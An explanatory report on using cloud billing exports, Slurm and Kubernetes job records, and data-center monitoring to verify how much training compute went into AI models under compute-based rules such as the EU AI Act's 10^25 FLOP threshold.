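# Cloud bills, job-scheduler logs and data-center monitoring as evidence of AI compute use

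## What would a regulator want to learn about compute use?

Developers train artificial intelligence (AI) models on large numbers of specialized chips, and the companies that run those chips keep records of the work. Cloud companies keep invoices, job schedulers log the jobs they assign on shared machines, and data-center monitoring systems store readings such as power draw and network traffic. Companies collect these records to bill customers, share out scarce machines and find faults. Regulators could use them to check how much calculation went into a model. Several AI rules impose duties based on that amount, but the authorities that apply those rules mostly have to rely on the developer's own figure.

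### Chips, clusters and training runs

The chips are accelerators, designed for the kind of arithmetic that AI needs. Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) are the best-known accelerators, and Google designs its own, the TPU. A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is a single calculation such as an addition or a multiplication. The Nvidia H100, a widely used GPU, has a peak speed of 989 trillion FLOP per second, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025).

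One chip is far too slow for a large model, so developers use a cluster, which is many accelerators joined by a fast network to work on one task. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) notes that large-scale AI work often takes thousands of chips at once. A training run is the computation that produces a model's parameters, the numbers that a neural network adjusts as it works through its data. Training compute is the total number of FLOP in that run, and it grows with the size of the model and the amount of data. One of the Commission's examples is a language model with 3.8 billion parameters, trained on 3.3 trillion tokens (fragments of text), which used about 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. Running a trained model for users is called inference. Inference can use the same chips, so a large cluster does not by itself show that anyone is training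 a model.

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) explains that many developers rent chips from a cloud provider because clusters are expensive to build and cheaper to run at scale. Others run their own data centers, belong to a company that does, or have a close partnership with one. Heim and colleagues cite Meta as a company that supplies compute mainly to itself, and OpenAI's arrangement with Microsoft as a partnership.

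When a developer rents chips, the provider has a record of how many the developer rented and for how long, and a commercial interest in charging for all of them. A developer that owns its cluster needs no invoice, and any logs are its own.

### Why the rules count operations

Compute appeals to lawmakers because it is physical, whereas data, algorithms and finished models are easy to copy and hard to track. Sastry and colleagues give four reasons why computing hardware is different: large clusters can be detected, owners can exclude people from using them, the amount of computation can be measured, and a few firms dominate key steps in making the chips. The Commission adds that training compute combines a model's size and the quantity of its training data in a single number, which a developer can estimate fairly easily, even before training starts.

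Lawmakers have drawn several lines on this scale.

| Threshold | Source of the rule | Consequence | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10^23 FLOP, for a model that can generate language, or images or video from text | Commission guidelines on the EU AI Act | An indication that the model is "general-purpose", which brings documentation and copyright duties | In use; the guidelines do not bind developers |
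| More than 10^25 FLOP | EU AI Act, Article 51 | A presumption that the model has "high-impact capabilities" and so poses systemic risk; the developer must notify the Commission | In force |
| More than 10^26 operations | US Executive Order 14110 | The developer reports to the federal government | Revoked January 2025 |
| More than 10^23 operations, mainly on biological sequence data | US Executive Order 14110 | The same | Revoked January 2025 |
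| A cluster with a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second, in one data center with networking above 100 Gbit/s | US Executive Order 14110 | Whoever acquires, develops or possesses the cluster reports its existence, location and power | Revoked January 2025 |

The American thresholds come from section 4.2 of the order (Federal Register, 2023) and were to apply until the Secretary of Commerce set others. President Trump revoked the whole order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office (White House, *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions*, 2025). Congress has not replaced it with a mandatory federal regime. California, New York and Illinois have since enacted laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting for frontier AI, the most capable models of the day, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) from the American Enterprise Institute,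 a think tank.

The European Commission's *Article 51* page, which gives the text of the Act as at 27 July 2026, still has the EU threshold at its original 10^25. The Commission can change the figure by a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation. A review of the threshold was among its priorities for 2026, according to an internal note described in LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). In April, however, Bertuzzi wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) that the Commission had not committed to a change, and that observers expected tens of models to cross the threshold within months. The Commission's power to impose fines under these provisions began on 2 August 2026.

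Training compute for the leading systems has doubled about every six months, according to an estimate cited in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026). At that pace, a fixed threshold that singled out a handful of models when lawmakers chose it covers many more a few years later. Compute also only roughly indicates how dangerous a model is. The Commission calls it an "imperfect proxy" for what a model can do, and its guidelines allow exceptions in both directions. For example, a model that only transcribes speech is not general-purpose even if its training took 10^24 FLOP. Sastry and colleagues warn that better algorithms get more out of the same compute, and that some narrow models could be dangerous with very little of it. These are reasons to treat a compute figure as a trigger for closer inspection, but the figure still needs to be right because the duties depend on it.

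At present, regulated companies report their own compute use. Under the AI Act, a developer (the model's "provider", in the Act's language) estimates its training compute and must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing 10^25 FLOP or learning that it will. It may use any method it judges accurate to within 30% of the reported estimate, as long as it documents its assumptions. That margin is reasonable for an estimate made before training begins, but it is wide near the threshold. A developer that reports 8 × 10^24 FLOP in good faith may have used 1.04 × 10^25.

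The American order worked in much the same way, with developers reporting their models and owners reporting their clusters. As a partial exception, it told the Secretary of Commerce to propose rules requiring American cloud providers to report foreign customers' large training runs.

Sastry and colleagues say that computing power is easy to measure, report and verify. Ansari's review of the rules in the EU, the United States and Britain finds measurement and reporting, but no independent technical means of checking that a reported figure is accurate or that a developer has disclosed every run it should have. Both can be right, since compute use may be easy to verify with full access to the machine and very hard to verify from a form alone. Heim and colleagues think that self-reporting by AI companies may become unreliable as the incentives to obscure the results grow. Existing records might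 supply some of the missing verification without new hardware.

### Capacity, use and purpose

People who propose to check compute from records often run together three facts that need separate evidence.

**How much capacity did someone have?** Capacity depends on how many chips a company owned or rented, of what type, and for how long. The usual unit is the chip-hour, which is one accelerator allocated for one hour, whether or not it did any work. The American cluster threshold was based only on capacity. It corresponds to about 100,000 H100s, using the Commission's figure for that chip. At full theoretical speed, such a cluster would pass 10^26 operations in less than twelve days.

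**How much of the capacity did they use?** Chips spend time waiting for data, other chips and repairs, and they rarely come close to their peak speed. Utilization is the share of peak speed that the work achieved. Monitoring tools often use the word more loosely, and confusing the two meanings can make an estimate badly wrong. The Commission assumes 50% utilization in its worked examples.

A regulator would want to know what the compute was used for. Compute thresholds for models apply to training, so hours that a cluster spent on inference or a weather simulation do not count towards them.

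A hypothetical example shows how much utilization and the split between training and serving matter. Suppose a company has 10,000 H100s for 30 days. That is 7.2 million chip-hours, which at peak speed would yield 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP, well over the EU's threshold of 10^25. At 50% utilization the total falls to 1.3 × 10^25, still over the threshold, but at 35% it is 9 × 10^24, which is under. If utilization is 50% but a third of the hours went to serving users, training accounts for about 8.5 × 10^24, which is also under. A regulator who knew only the number of chips and the dates could conclude only that the company was able to cross the threshold. Because capacity sets an upper limit on compute use, it is good evidence that a company stayed under the threshold, provided the regulator has found all of its chips, but weak evidence that the company crossed it.

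Capacity is visible earlier than use, because developers reserve chips before a large run begins, while a record of use exists only after the chips have run. The AI Act relies on this early planning. According to one of its recitals, a developer who has planned and allocated its compute can tell in advance whether the model will meet the threshold.

A regulator would need to know more about the purpose of a computation than whether it was training. Under the Commission's guidelines, the cumulative compute of a systemic-risk model generally includes everything that contributed to the model's capabilities. If a developer generates 100 samples of private synthetic data and trains on the best ten, the compute for all 100 counts. Compute used to test the finished model does not count, and neither does compute used in a failed synthetic-data experiment whose results the developer discards. These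 distinctions make legal sense, but they leave very little trace in machine records. Two batches of generated text could produce identical log entries even though the developer would have to count one and could leave out the other.

The American order raised the same difficulty with its lower threshold for biology, which applied only to models trained mainly on biological sequences. Heim and colleagues argue that information cloud providers largely have already can show how much compute a task consumed (compute accounting) and whether it was, say, large-scale training or inference (workload classification), without anyone looking at the customer's code or data. They say that verifying anything more detailed, including the type of training data, is not currently possible without direct access to that code and data. If they are right, an official with a provider's ordinary records might have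 been able to apply the 10^26 threshold, but could not have applied the one for biology.

### Three tests of a record

A record that answers the right question may still be poor evidence. One issue is whether an authority has the legal power to obtain it. Three others concern the record itself and determine how much officials can rely on it once they have it.

A regulator would first want to know whether the record covers all the compute that went into the model. Training compute under the AI Act is cumulative, so the total may include a main run at one company in spring, synthetic data generation at another in summer, and fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of data) somewhere else in autumn. A developer might split its work this way because of price and availability, or deliberately to keep each part below a reporting threshold, which bankers call structuring. Either way, each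 provider sees only its own portion, and nothing adds the portions together. Ansari names this as the main limitation of billing records and other provider data.

A regulator would also want evidence that is hard to falsify. The concern is the operator, who runs the cluster and controls its software and logs. A tenant usually cannot edit its cloud provider's invoices, but the provider can in principle, and a developer that runs its own cluster can alter its logs or not keep them. The risk depends on what the operator stands to gain. A cloud provider with thousands of customers has little to gain by hiding one tenant's training run, while a provider that depends on a single AI company for its business has more. Ansari proposes evidence that would show signs of tampering, modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency's inspections, instead of systems that nobody can tamper with. This is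 probably a better standard than perfect security.

Third, a regulator would want to learn about compute use on clusters that developers own. Records that exist only where someone rents chips will miss companies that bought their own, including some of the largest developers. Heim and colleagues want any oversight scheme to treat a company's internal supply of compute like a cloud service, so that companies can't avoid oversight by supplying themselves. This would bring those companies into scope, but it would not create a second party with its own copy of the figures.

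A record can do well on one of these tests and badly on another. A cloud invoice, for example, is hard for the tenant to alter but doesn't cover chips in the tenant's own building.

The main alternative to such records is on-chip metering, in which protected circuits or firmware inside the accelerator would count its computation directly, whoever owned the chip. Ansari says on-chip metering still needs research and development, while billing records are ready to use now.

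## What does a cloud bill record?

To calculate a cloud bill, the provider logs which machines a tenant held and for how long, then multiplies the hours by a price. In the simplest kind of rental, a regulator could read the tenant's chip-hours from the bill. Under longer contracts, the tenant pays for access to chips whether or not it uses them, so the bill is a much poorer guide to its actual use.

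### From machine to payment

A hypothetical developer rents 125 machines for 20 days in June to train a model. Each machine holds eight accelerator chips, so the developer has 1,000 chips for 480 hours. It rents on demand, paying by the hour with no advance commitment.

1. The developer asks for the machines and the provider's software assigns them. No other tenant can now use those chips.
2. A meter logs the time. Depending on the provider, it counts in units from a second to an hour, according to Heim and colleagues.
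3. The billing system looks up the price of that type of machine and takes off any discount the developer negotiated. At an invented price of $3 per chip-hour, 480,000 chip-hours cost $1.44 million.
4. The provider adds up the month's charges and issues an invoice.
5. The developer pays.

Billing records become less detailed from meter to invoice to payment. The meter has entries for every machine, the invoice may have one line for the whole month, and the payment shows only the total. The most useful record for estimating compute is the itemized usage file behind the invoice, which large providers let their customers export.

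Google Cloud's *Structure of Detailed data export* describes one such file. Google Cloud divides all usage into hourly windows, so the June run would produce at least 480 entries for each machine, and more where processors, memory and accelerators have separate prices. Providers have traditionally used different names for the same things, which makes their files hard to combine. The Joint Development Foundation's *FinOps Open Cost and Usage Specification* (2026), known as FOCUS, is an open standard that defines a common set of columns for these files.

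| Information | Google Cloud's detailed export | FOCUS |
|---|---|---|
| Account that receives the bill | `billing_account_id` | Billing Account ID |
| Part of the customer's organization | `project.id` | Sub Account ID |
| Type of machine or product | `machine_spec` label, `sku.id` | SKU ID, Resource Type |
| Individual machine | `resource.global_name` | Resource ID |
| Location | `location.region` | Region ID |
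| Start and end | `usage_start_time`, `usage_end_time` | Charge Period Start, Charge Period End |
| Quantity | `usage.amount`, `usage.unit` | Consumed Quantity, Consumed Unit |
| Charge | `cost` | Billed Cost |
| Reserved but unused capacity | `is_unused_reservation` label | Capacity Reservation Status |

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, also exports hourly entries with an identifier for each resource, and lists the paying account separately from the account that used the machines. FOCUS requires every entry to have a billing account, a start and an end. Its columns for region, individual machine and quantity consumed are conditional, and a provider may leave them empty in some entries.

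The main FOCUS table has no column for the number of operations or the chip's utilization, so a week in which the developer kept all 1,000 chips idle would look like any other. It also has no column showing whether the chips were used for training or inference. Tenants can label their machines, for example with a project name, but they choose the wording, and Google Cloud applies a label only to usage after the date the tenant added it.

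The file may also be incomplete. A Google Cloud customer has to turn on the export, and depending on where it stores the data, the file starts either at the beginning of the previous month or on the day the export was turned on. If the customer turns the export off for a while, that period may be missing. The provider's own billing data may still cover a period missing from the customer's copy, so the provider is the better source.

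Heim and colleagues note that providers also meter data moving in and out of a cluster, and sometimes charge for it. The timing and volume of this traffic can help show whether machines elsewhere took part in the same run. Billing data contains few other clues to work that spans more than one site.

### The same run under four contracts

A developer that needs a thousand chips at once may not want to depend on whatever is free that day. It can reserve a block, which is a fixed number of chips for a fixed period, usually days or months. For longer periods, it can sign a take-or-pay contract, which commits it to a minimum payment over several years whether or not it uses the capacity. It can also lease a whole data center building and install its own chips, while the landlord supplies space, power and cooling.

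The invented invoices below all cover the June training run of 480,000 chip-hours.

| Contract | Lines on the June invoice | Total | If the developer had run nothing in June |
|---|---|---|---|
| On demand | 1,000 chips × 480 hours at $3.00 | $1,440,000 | No charge, provided it gave up the machines |
| One-month reserved block | 1,000 chips × 720 hours at $2.50 | $1,800,000 | Same total |
| Three-year take-or-pay | Monthly installment for 1,000 chips | $1,460,000 | Same total |
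| Lease of a small building | 1,500 kW of power capacity at $150 per kW; 720,000 kWh of electricity at $0.08 | $282,600 | Same rent, less electricity |

Only the on-demand invoice gives the right number of chip-hours. The bill for the reserved block shows 720,000, which is 50% too high, because the developer paid for the whole month but trained for only 20 days.

The usage file can correct some of this. Google Cloud labels reserved capacity that no machine occupied, so the file for the reserved block could show 480,000 chip-hours as used and 240,000 as unused. "Used" means only that the tenant had machines running on the reservation, and the chips may have been waiting for data. FOCUS has a similar label, but it requires the reservation's identifier only on entries for unused capacity and recommends it on the rest.

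The take-or-pay invoice does not show the run, because it looks the same every month of the contract. At an invented price of $2 per chip-hour, the three-year total of $52.6 million buys about 26.3 million chip-hours, roughly 55 times what the run needed. A regulator could work out that the developer had the right to about 730,000 chip-hours in an average month, which is a useful upper limit. To learn how many of them went into this model, it would have to ask for the provider's allocation or usage data.

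The building lease doesn't list chips. The rent depends on power capacity, and only the electricity charge varies with the developer's usage. Converting that charge into chip-hours would require knowing which chips are in the building and how much of the power goes to cooling and other equipment.

Long contracts may be taking a larger share of the market. The *2025 Annual Report* of CoreWeave, a cloud provider that specializes in AI, says that the company's average contract lengthened from four years to five during 2025. Its backlog of contracted revenue grew from $15 billion to $66.8 billion. These figures cover only one company, but CoreWeave says that nine of the ten leading model developers use its cloud.

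A large contract is only a promise of compute. CoreWeave's backlog includes revenue that is subject to delivery and availability, and its contracts start either on a fixed date or when it delivers the capacity. A delivery record would be better evidence of when the compute became available, because the signing date could be too early by however long the provider took to build the cluster.

Payments may not coincide with usage. A tenant that pays for a year in advance makes one large payment in January and may pay nothing in June, when its model is training. FOCUS therefore includes both billed cost, which follows the invoice, and effective cost, which spreads the advance payment over the usage it covers. Microsoft uses the same definition of billed cost in its FOCUS file. AWS's *Cost and usage dashboard* has a column for amortized cost, which spreads reservation fees across the billing period.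 Anyone inferring compute from spending needs to know which figure they have.

Even with the right cost figure, an estimate of compute hours can be wrong if it uses the wrong price. AWS's *Line item details* includes a "blended" rate, the average cost of a product across all the accounts in an organization. If one subsidiary paid full price and another had a discount, dividing the full-price subsidiary's bill by the blended rate would overstate its hours. If the file has a quantity column, using that is safer than calculating hours from cost.

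### Resellers, credits and corrections

The company that sends the bill may not be the one that runs the chips. Suppose a cloud provider sells capacity to a reseller, which rents it to the invented developer. The provider's invoice names the reseller, and the reseller's invoice names the developer. A regulator that collected invoices only from large providers would find the chip-hours but attribute them to the reseller.

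FOCUS has separate columns for the company that sells the service, the one that issues the invoice and the one that hosts the machines. Every entry must name the seller and the invoice issuer. The host column, which would point a regulator to the physical cluster, must be in the file, but a provider can leave it blank. Billed cost is zero on charges from a company that doesn't issue the invoice, so a search for large bills could miss large amounts of use.

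Google Cloud gives a reseller's customers their own subaccounts, and the usage file identifies the subaccount instead of the reseller's main account. The regulator can therefore tell customers apart, but still needs the reseller to say who is behind each subaccount. The US Department of Commerce recognized this problem in 2024, when it proposed customer identification rules that, as Heim and colleagues describe them, would have covered foreign resellers as well as American providers.

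Credits make the amount owed an even less reliable measure of compute. Google Cloud treats promotional credits as a form of payment, and it also issues credits for free trials, large commitments and failures to meet its service guarantees. If the invented developer had $1.44 million in credits, it would owe nothing for its June run. The usage file would still list all 480,000 chip-hours, with the charge and the credit as separate amounts.

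Providers can also correct charges after issuing a bill. In one Google Cloud example, the company charges a customer $10 for usage on 1 January when the correct charge was $5. It leaves the January invoice unchanged and adds two lines dated 1 January to the February invoice, one of minus $10 to cancel the original charge and one of $5 to replace it.

The usage quantities in these lines can change in the same way. An analyst who deleted the negative entries as errors would count the same hours twice, and one who stopped at the January invoice would miss the correction. Google Cloud adds new lines and keeps the old ones, so the file preserves a history of the changes. Google Cloud also classifies each adjustment, so a reader can separate corrections to usage from corrections to price and from goodwill payments, which are not evidence of compute use.

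Usage that a service reports late may appear on the following month's invoice, so a run that finished on 30 June could have some of its last hours on the July bill. To total a training run, an analyst should sort entries by usage date, and by invoice month only when checking the total against what the customer paid. FOCUS files can include a note of which periods are complete and when the provider last updated them, which a regulator could use to judge whether it is too early to calculate the total.

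### What tenants can change

Heim and colleagues looked at billing data as part of a wider survey of what providers know about their customers. They held six interviews with large and small commercial providers between October 2023 and February 2024, and read the privacy policies of AWS, CoreWeave, FluidStack, Google Cloud, Lambda Labs and Microsoft. They sorted the data into five groups.

| Data | Examples | Do providers collect it? | Can a customer falsify or avoid it? |
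|---|---|---|---|
| Customer information | Name, billing address, payment card, IP address | Yes | Customers can falsify much of it |
| Billing-related technical data | Hardware requested, hours of use | Yes | Altering it is very difficult or impossible |
| Cluster data | Power consumption, network traffic between machines | Yes | Customers could modify their work to avoid some checks, probably at a cost in speed |
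| Machine data | Activity of accelerator cores, memory traffic | Some do | As for cluster data |
| Contents of the work | Code, training data, model settings | No; providers typically cannot inspect or keep it | Does not arise without collection |

The judgment that billing data is reliable rests on interviews and published policies, not on attempts to alter a bill. Providers also have an interest in describing their billing as reliable. The judgment is still plausible, because the meter runs on the provider's side.

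The judgment covers customers but not the provider itself, and the finding about customers' identities is much weaker. A provider may record the right number of hours under a false name, or under the name of a company whose owners are unknown. Heim and colleagues suggest that providers borrow from banks' checks on high-risk customers, which look into who ultimately owns a company.

They found that providers typically keep these records securely, for as long as regulations or their own business needs require. Last month's invoice will probably still be available, but records for a model whose training began two years ago may not be. A regulator that relied on business practice alone could find that the detailed usage data was gone and only the totals remained in the accounts.

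Since those interviews, bills have become easier to compare. Google Cloud's *Structure of FOCUS data export* describes a version of its usage file in the common format, and Microsoft has one too. Version 1.3 of FOCUS added a table of contract commitments. Version 1.4 added a table of invoice lines, so a reader can check whether the itemized usage adds up to the invoice total. The Joint Development Foundation also intends the format for companies' internal computing platforms, which could make self-supplied compute easier to compare with rented compute.

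A common format does not show how a provider measures usage. In 2024, Heim and colleagues reported that no major provider had published its exact procedures for allocating, measuring and invoicing usage. An auditor would need those procedures to judge whether the hours in the file are right. The finding on tampering also becomes less useful as multi-year contracts grow, because a tenant has no reason to alter an invoice that would be the same whatever the tenant did.

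### When a cost figure is not a bill

Developers sometimes publish a cost that looks like a cloud bill and isn't one. The best-known example comes from DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company. Its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) put the training of the V3 model at $5.576 million, which it calculated as follows:

- 2.664 million chip-hours for pre-training, the main stage, in which the model learns from a large body of text
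- 119,000 chip-hours to extend the length of text that the model can handle
- 5,000 chip-hours for post-training, the later stage that adjusts the model's behavior
- a total of 2.788 million chip-hours on Nvidia's H800, at an assumed rental price of $2 each.

The report calls the 2,048 chips "our cluster", so there may never have been a rental invoice. The $2 is an assumption that lets readers compare the run with others.

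The cost estimate depends heavily on the assumed hourly price, so chip-hours are more useful than cost for a compute threshold. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) estimated V3's training independently, using the size of the model and its training data, at about 2.5 million chip-hours and $2.9 million. Its chip-hours are within about 10% of DeepSeek's, but its cost is roughly half because its price works out at about $1.16 per chip-hour.

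The hours may also be calculated rather than measured. DeepSeek says that each trillion tokens of pre-training took 180,000 chip-hours and that it trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Multiplying the two gives exactly the 2.664 million chip-hours it reports. This suggests that the company multiplied a typical speed by the amount of data, although it could instead have divided a logged total by the number of tokens to get an average. If it did use a typical speed, the total might leave out restarts and other lost time that a bill would include.

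*Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), which collects published training figures, includes a similar case. MiniMax, another Chinese developer, reported 258,048 H800 hours for three weeks of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on its M1 model. That is exactly 512 chips × 24 hours × 21 days, so it appears to be the time the chips were reserved. The paper also lists about 6 million H200 hours for the Apertus-70B model and 2.1 million H100 hours for gpt-oss, with no cost for either. Those entries would be more useful to a regulator than a cost without hours.

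DeepSeek states that its total covers only the official training of V3, excluding earlier research and experiments with architectures, algorithms and data. Its next major paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), reports using 512 H800s for about 198 hours to train R1-Zero and about 80 hours to train R1, plus 5,000 chip-hours to create training data. The preparatory experiments used a smaller model on a different chip, the A100, and the paper's account of training costs gives no hours for them. A cloud bill for the whole project would have included every hour of rented time, whether or not the experiments succeeded.

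Few developers publish how much compute they used for experiments they don't report. One exception is *DeepLoop* (2026), a research paper on small language models, which lists about 3,700 H200 hours for its reported language-modeling results and about 7,000 more for experiments it leaves out. The published runs account for about a third of the project's compute. The ratio could be very different for a large commercial model, where a single run uses far more compute than the tests that precede it. The paper's run times come from an experiment-tracking tool on a cluster that uses the Slurm scheduler. These records separate one run from another, which an invoice usually does not.

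## What do Slurm, Kubernetes and data-center monitoring record?

A cloud provider's meter can show that a developer held 125 machines in June, but not how the developer divided them among its tasks. A scheduler assigns machines to tasks and can save a record of every task it runs. Like invoices, these job records count chips and hours, not calculations. Monitoring systems also record how hard the hardware was working, but operators usually keep those readings for a much shorter time than job records.

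### What a scheduler does

Researchers at an AI company usually want more chips than the company has, and a scheduler allocates machines among them. A researcher submits a job, which is a program and a request for resources, such as 120 machines with eight chips each for up to 14 days. The scheduler puts the job in a queue and starts it when enough machines are free. It frees the machines when the program ends, the researcher stops it or the time runs out.

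A job scheduler has to track what each user requested, which machines each job holds and when the job started. A job record is a saved copy of that information.

Slurm and Kubernetes are free software, and both are common on AI clusters. Slurm comes from supercomputing centers, where almost every task has an end. Kubernetes became popular with companies that run websites and other services meant to stay up indefinitely. Slurm has a built-in job history, and Kubernetes mostly does not.

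### A job record, field by field

SchedMD, the company that develops Slurm, lists more than 100 fields in its manual page for *sacct*, the command that prints Slurm's job records. A regulator would need only about a dozen of them to add up chip-hours.

Suppose the invented developer from the billing examples runs Slurm on its 125 rented machines. It trains its model on 120 of them and keeps the other five for small tests and as spares. On 9 June one machine fails, and Slurm restarts the job on a slightly different set of machines. The record for the restarted job might contain the following.

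| Field | Invented record | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| `JobID` | 48213 | Slurm's number for the job; a restarted job keeps its number |
| `JobName` | main-v3 | A label that the user chose |
| `User` | mlee | Login name of the person who submitted the job |
| `Account` | pretraining | The team or project under which the job ran |
| `NodeList` | gpu[001-056,058-121] | The machines, which Slurm calls nodes; here there are 120 |
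| `AllocTRES` | billing=13440, cpu=13440, gres/gpu:h100=960, gres/gpu=960, mem=240000G, node=120 | The resources that the job held |
| `Submit` | 2026-06-09T00:02:11 | When the job entered the queue; a restart resets it |
| `Start` | 2026-06-09T04:00:00 | When the job got its machines |
| `End` | 2026-06-20T12:00:00 | When the job gave them up |
| `Elapsed` | 11-08:00:00 | 11 days and 8 hours |
| `Restarts` | 1 | How many times Slurm has restarted the job |
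| `State` | CANCELLED by 20417 | How the job ended; 20417 is the ID number of the user who stopped it |
| `ExitCode` | 0:0 | The code that the job's script returned, then the signal that ended it, if there was one |

The job held 960 chips for 272 hours, or 261,120 chip-hours. `AllocTRES` lists all 960 chips by type and again as a general total, so adding every entry would count them twice. In a real example from the slurm-users mailing list, a single A100 appears as both `gres/gpu:a100=1` and `gres/gpu=1`.

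The `billing` value is a score, not an amount of money, and Slurm uses it to compare how much of the cluster each user has consumed. According to SchedMD's *Trackable RESources (TRES)*, the operator can give chips, processors and memory different weights in the score. If the operator sets no weights, as in this example, the score is the number of ordinary processors.

No field is meant for the model's name, the training data or the number of operations. The job's name might contain a hint, but users choose what to write there. Slurm also stores the command the user typed and the directory in which the program ran, which may reveal more. If the operator enables it, Slurm can also save the job's script, the file of instructions that starts the program.

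### Adding up a training run

A training run usually spans several job records because machines fail, programs crash, and developers stop runs to change settings. The run then continues from a checkpoint, a saved copy of the partly trained model. The invented developer's June records might add up like this.

| Job | Chips | Hours | State | Chip-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48102, which crashed soon after starting | 960 | 2 | `FAILED` | 1,920 |
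| 48213, until the machine failed | 960 | 180 | `NODE_FAIL` | 172,800 |
| 48213, after the restart | 960 | 272 | `CANCELLED` | 261,120 |
| 400 short tests of the model | 8 each | 0.5 each | `COMPLETED` | 1,600 |
| Total | | | | 437,440 |

The cloud bill for the same month showed 480,000 chip-hours, 42,560 more than the scheduler recorded. The developer paid for those extra chip-hours while no job held the chips, because they were spares or because the main job was waiting to start. The scheduler's total is therefore closer to the compute that went into the model, although it still includes time when a job held chips and left them idle.

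A careless search of the records could greatly undercount chip-hours. By default, the `sacct` command prints only the latest record for each job number, so it would omit the 172,800 chip-hours from before the machine failed. An analyst who counted only jobs marked `COMPLETED` would find 1,600 chip-hours, less than 0.4% of the total.

A job's recorded final state is misleading because developers often end successful runs by canceling them. Konishi, Tsubouchi and Tsuruta (2026), in *SAKURAONE*, studied the job records of an 800-chip cluster in Japan and found that canceled jobs held 73.5% of all chip-hours. Researchers there set a high maximum number of training steps, watched the results and canceled the job when the model stopped improving. Failed jobs made up 16.9% of the records but only 0.3% of the chip-hours, since most crashed early.

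By default, `sacct` covers only the period since midnight on the cluster where someone runs it, and ordinary users see only their own jobs. A query for June returns any job that overlapped with June and gives its full running time, even if most of it fell in May, unless the analyst tells the command to cut times off at the month's boundaries. An official who receives a list of jobs would therefore need to see the query that produced it.

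### Where Slurm keeps its records

Slurm can write job records to a text file or to a database. SchedMD's *Accounting and Resource Limits* recommends using a separate program, SlurmDBD, which sits between the scheduler and the database and can collect records from several clusters in one place. This would be the most convenient arrangement for a regulator, because one query could cover everything a company ran under Slurm.

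Slurm keeps no accounting records unless the operator turns them on. The operator can set it to enforce limits on users without storing any information about their jobs. Records can also be lost by accident. When the database program is unavailable, the scheduler queues new records, and it starts dropping them if the queue fills.

A working Slurm database may still lack the most important number for measuring AI compute, the number of GPUs each job held. Slurm doesn't manage GPUs until the operator lists them in its configuration, as SchedMD's *Generic Resource (GRES) Scheduling* explains. Recording them is a separate step, because job accounting covers processors, memory, energy and machines by default, and the operator has to add GPUs. In *sacct cannot print GPU usage information*, a support request to SchedMD, Ole (2021) reported that he could see the GPU held by a running job but not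 the GPUs of finished jobs. SchedMD replied that the scheduler had to be configured to record them.

When a job's record omits the number of chips, an analyst could sometimes work it out from the list of machines. If every machine has eight chips and the job shared none of its machines, a job on 120 machines had 960 chips. This works for large training jobs, which normally take whole machines, but not for small jobs that share a machine.

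According to *slurmdbd.conf*, SchedMD's guide to the database settings, Slurm keeps job records indefinitely unless the operator sets a time limit. Large databases become slow and hard to manage, so many busy sites have a reason to set one. Archiving is off by default, and a site that purges old records without turning it on loses them permanently. Totals by user and account have a separate time limit, so a regulator who arrived after job records were purged might still learn how much computing a team had used, but not which jobs had used it.

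Slurm's configuration file doesn't always show how long a system keeps job records. Abignail (2020), in *can't lengthen my jobs log*, told the Slurm mailing list that he had set his system to keep job records for 12 months and then archive them, but that they were disappearing after about a day and he could find no archive files. His message doesn't identify the cause, and nothing suggests that anyone was hiding anything.

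### Why Kubernetes keeps less

A Kubernetes user describes what the cluster should be running, and the software tries to make the cluster match that description. The developer might ask for 120 copies of its training program, each with eight chips. Kubernetes finds machines for them, starts them and can replace any that fail. Each copy runs in a pod, the smallest unit of work that Kubernetes manages.

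While the run is under way, Kubernetes holds much the same information as Slurm. It records each pod's machine, number of chips requested, start time and current status. The analyst has to group the 120 pods together, usually using labels that the developer or its software attached to them.

Slurm and Kubernetes differ in what they keep after a run ends. Kubernetes' database describes the cluster's current state, and when a person or program deletes a pod, the pod's entry is removed too. By default, other records are also kept only briefly, or until someone decides to clean them up.

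| Kubernetes record | What happens by default |
|---|---|
| Events, which are short messages such as "assigned to machine 57" | Kubernetes deletes them after one hour |
| Finished pods | They stay until a person or program deletes them; automatic cleanup starts when the cluster has more than 12,500 |
| Finished Jobs, a type of entry for tasks that are supposed to end | They stay until a person or program deletes them, unless the user sets a timer |
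| Jobs that run on a repeating schedule | Kubernetes keeps the last three successes and the last failure |
| Audit log of requests to Kubernetes | Kubernetes writes none until the operator sets a policy for it |

If the invented developer had used Kubernetes and cleaned up on 21 June, an official who arrived in July would probably find no trace of the run in Kubernetes itself. The official would have to rely on an audit log, a monitoring database or a separate queueing system, if the company had installed one.

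Some companies add a lasting job history to Kubernetes. *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* (2024) describes Acme, a data center at Shanghai AI Laboratory in China. Its Seren cluster uses a scheduler built on Slurm, and its Kalos cluster uses one built on Kubernetes. The scheduler database supplied job logs for both, with submission, start and end times, final status, requested chips and working directory. An operator that uses Kubernetes can therefore have records as good as Slurm's. But each company decides what to add, so a regulator could not count on finding the same fields at another company.

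### What monitoring adds

Job records show that chips were allocated to someone, but not whether the chips were doing any work. Operators track that through telemetry, the readings they take from running hardware to spot faults and wasted capacity.

At Acme, the laboratory used three common tools and sampled every 15 seconds. Nvidia's Data Center GPU Manager (DCGM) collected readings from the chips. IPMI, a standard interface built into servers, supplied power readings. Prometheus, a free monitoring database, stored data on processor, memory and network use. Konishi and colleagues had network readings only once a minute, and a group at Harvard had chip readings at the same interval.

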